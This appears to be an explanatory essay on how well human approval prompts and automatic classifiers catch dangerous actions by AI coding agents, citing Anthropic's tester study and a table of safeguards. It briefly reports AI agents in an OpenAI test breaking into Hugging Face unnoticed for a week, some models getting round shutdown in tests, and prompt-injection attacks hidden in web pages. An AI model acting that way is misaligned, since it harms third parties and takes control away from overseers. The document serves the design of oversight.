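In 2026 Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request among ordinary ones. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. At some point, an AI agent's request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command. The test changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no harm.

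The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

People and the classifier together would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. The numbers are small, but people seem to have been worse than usual at spotting the commands that the classifier missed.

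In everyday use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. But suppose a supervisor in the off-switch example lets through 86% of bad actions, as the testers did, and refuses 3% of good ones. Waiting for this supervisor is worth 0.70, the same as letting the machine act alone. Their approval would still help if the bad actions were much worse, but it protects far less than one might expect from a prompt on every command.

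This comparison calls for caution. Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, and might have been more careful with their own. Every tester saw a dangerous command, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe commands. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions include a block, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistaken.

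Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. In an outside test, attacks hidden as instructions in web pages and files never succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent.

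Even in auto mode, the user has to go back to approving actions by hand if the classifier blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. A user who has been away for an hour then has to take over when the work has become unusual, like a driver whose car has reached a situation its automation can't handle. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may review actions better than the testers did if they do it twice a day instead of 50 times an hour, but the study did not test that.

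### Someone has to notice

All these arrangements assume that somebody knows the agent needs stopping. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it did not find out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It then moved to contain them.

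Johnsen and Park estimate that people can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so an agent could finish many turns in that time. The ten-minute figure comes from industries such as oil and shipping, and a programmer can press "stop" within a second of seeing something wrong, but only if they are already watching.

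### Tested safeguards and borrowed ones

Few safeguards for AI agents are supported by direct evidence, and much of that evidence comes from the companies that sell the agents. The other safeguards are based on theory or on experience with other machines.

| Safeguard | Evidence from AI | What the rest of the case rests on |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic check on each action | Caught 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study | Automatic protection in reactors |
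| A person approves every action | Caught 13.6% in the same study | Research on attention to rare events |
| A person approves the plan | Users reject 39% of plans, for unknown reasons | Bainbridge's case for keeping people involved |
| A stop that doesn't need the agent's cooperation | Some models got round a shutdown in tests | Carey's model and emergency stops |
| Limits on what the agent can reach | Mostly engineering reasoning | Flight limits and Tesla's 10 mph cap |
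| Training with unexpected faults | Little or none | Experiments with pilots |
| A second human reviewer | Little or none | Reactor crews and bypass permits |

The high rejection rate for plans is promising because it suggests that people read them. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. Anthropic could test whether users would notice by planting a dangerous step in a plan, as it did with single commands.

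Limiting what an agent can reach is probably the safest idea to borrow. An agent without the password to the live database cannot delete the database, even if its user approves the command without reading it. But the limits take work to set. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off part of the computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability.

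Training is harder to apply to AI agents, because an instructor may not know how next month's agent will fail. A second reviewer who approves 50 prompts an hour would probably tire as the first did.

Asking people less often may help more. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human attention as limited and studies when an agent should call on it. An agent might handle reversible steps under an automatic check and ask a person only before it deletes, publishes or pays for something. The request could show what would change and whether the user could undo it. To test this, researchers would have to plant both dangerous commands and odd-looking safe ones among the requests and count how many of each people refused.
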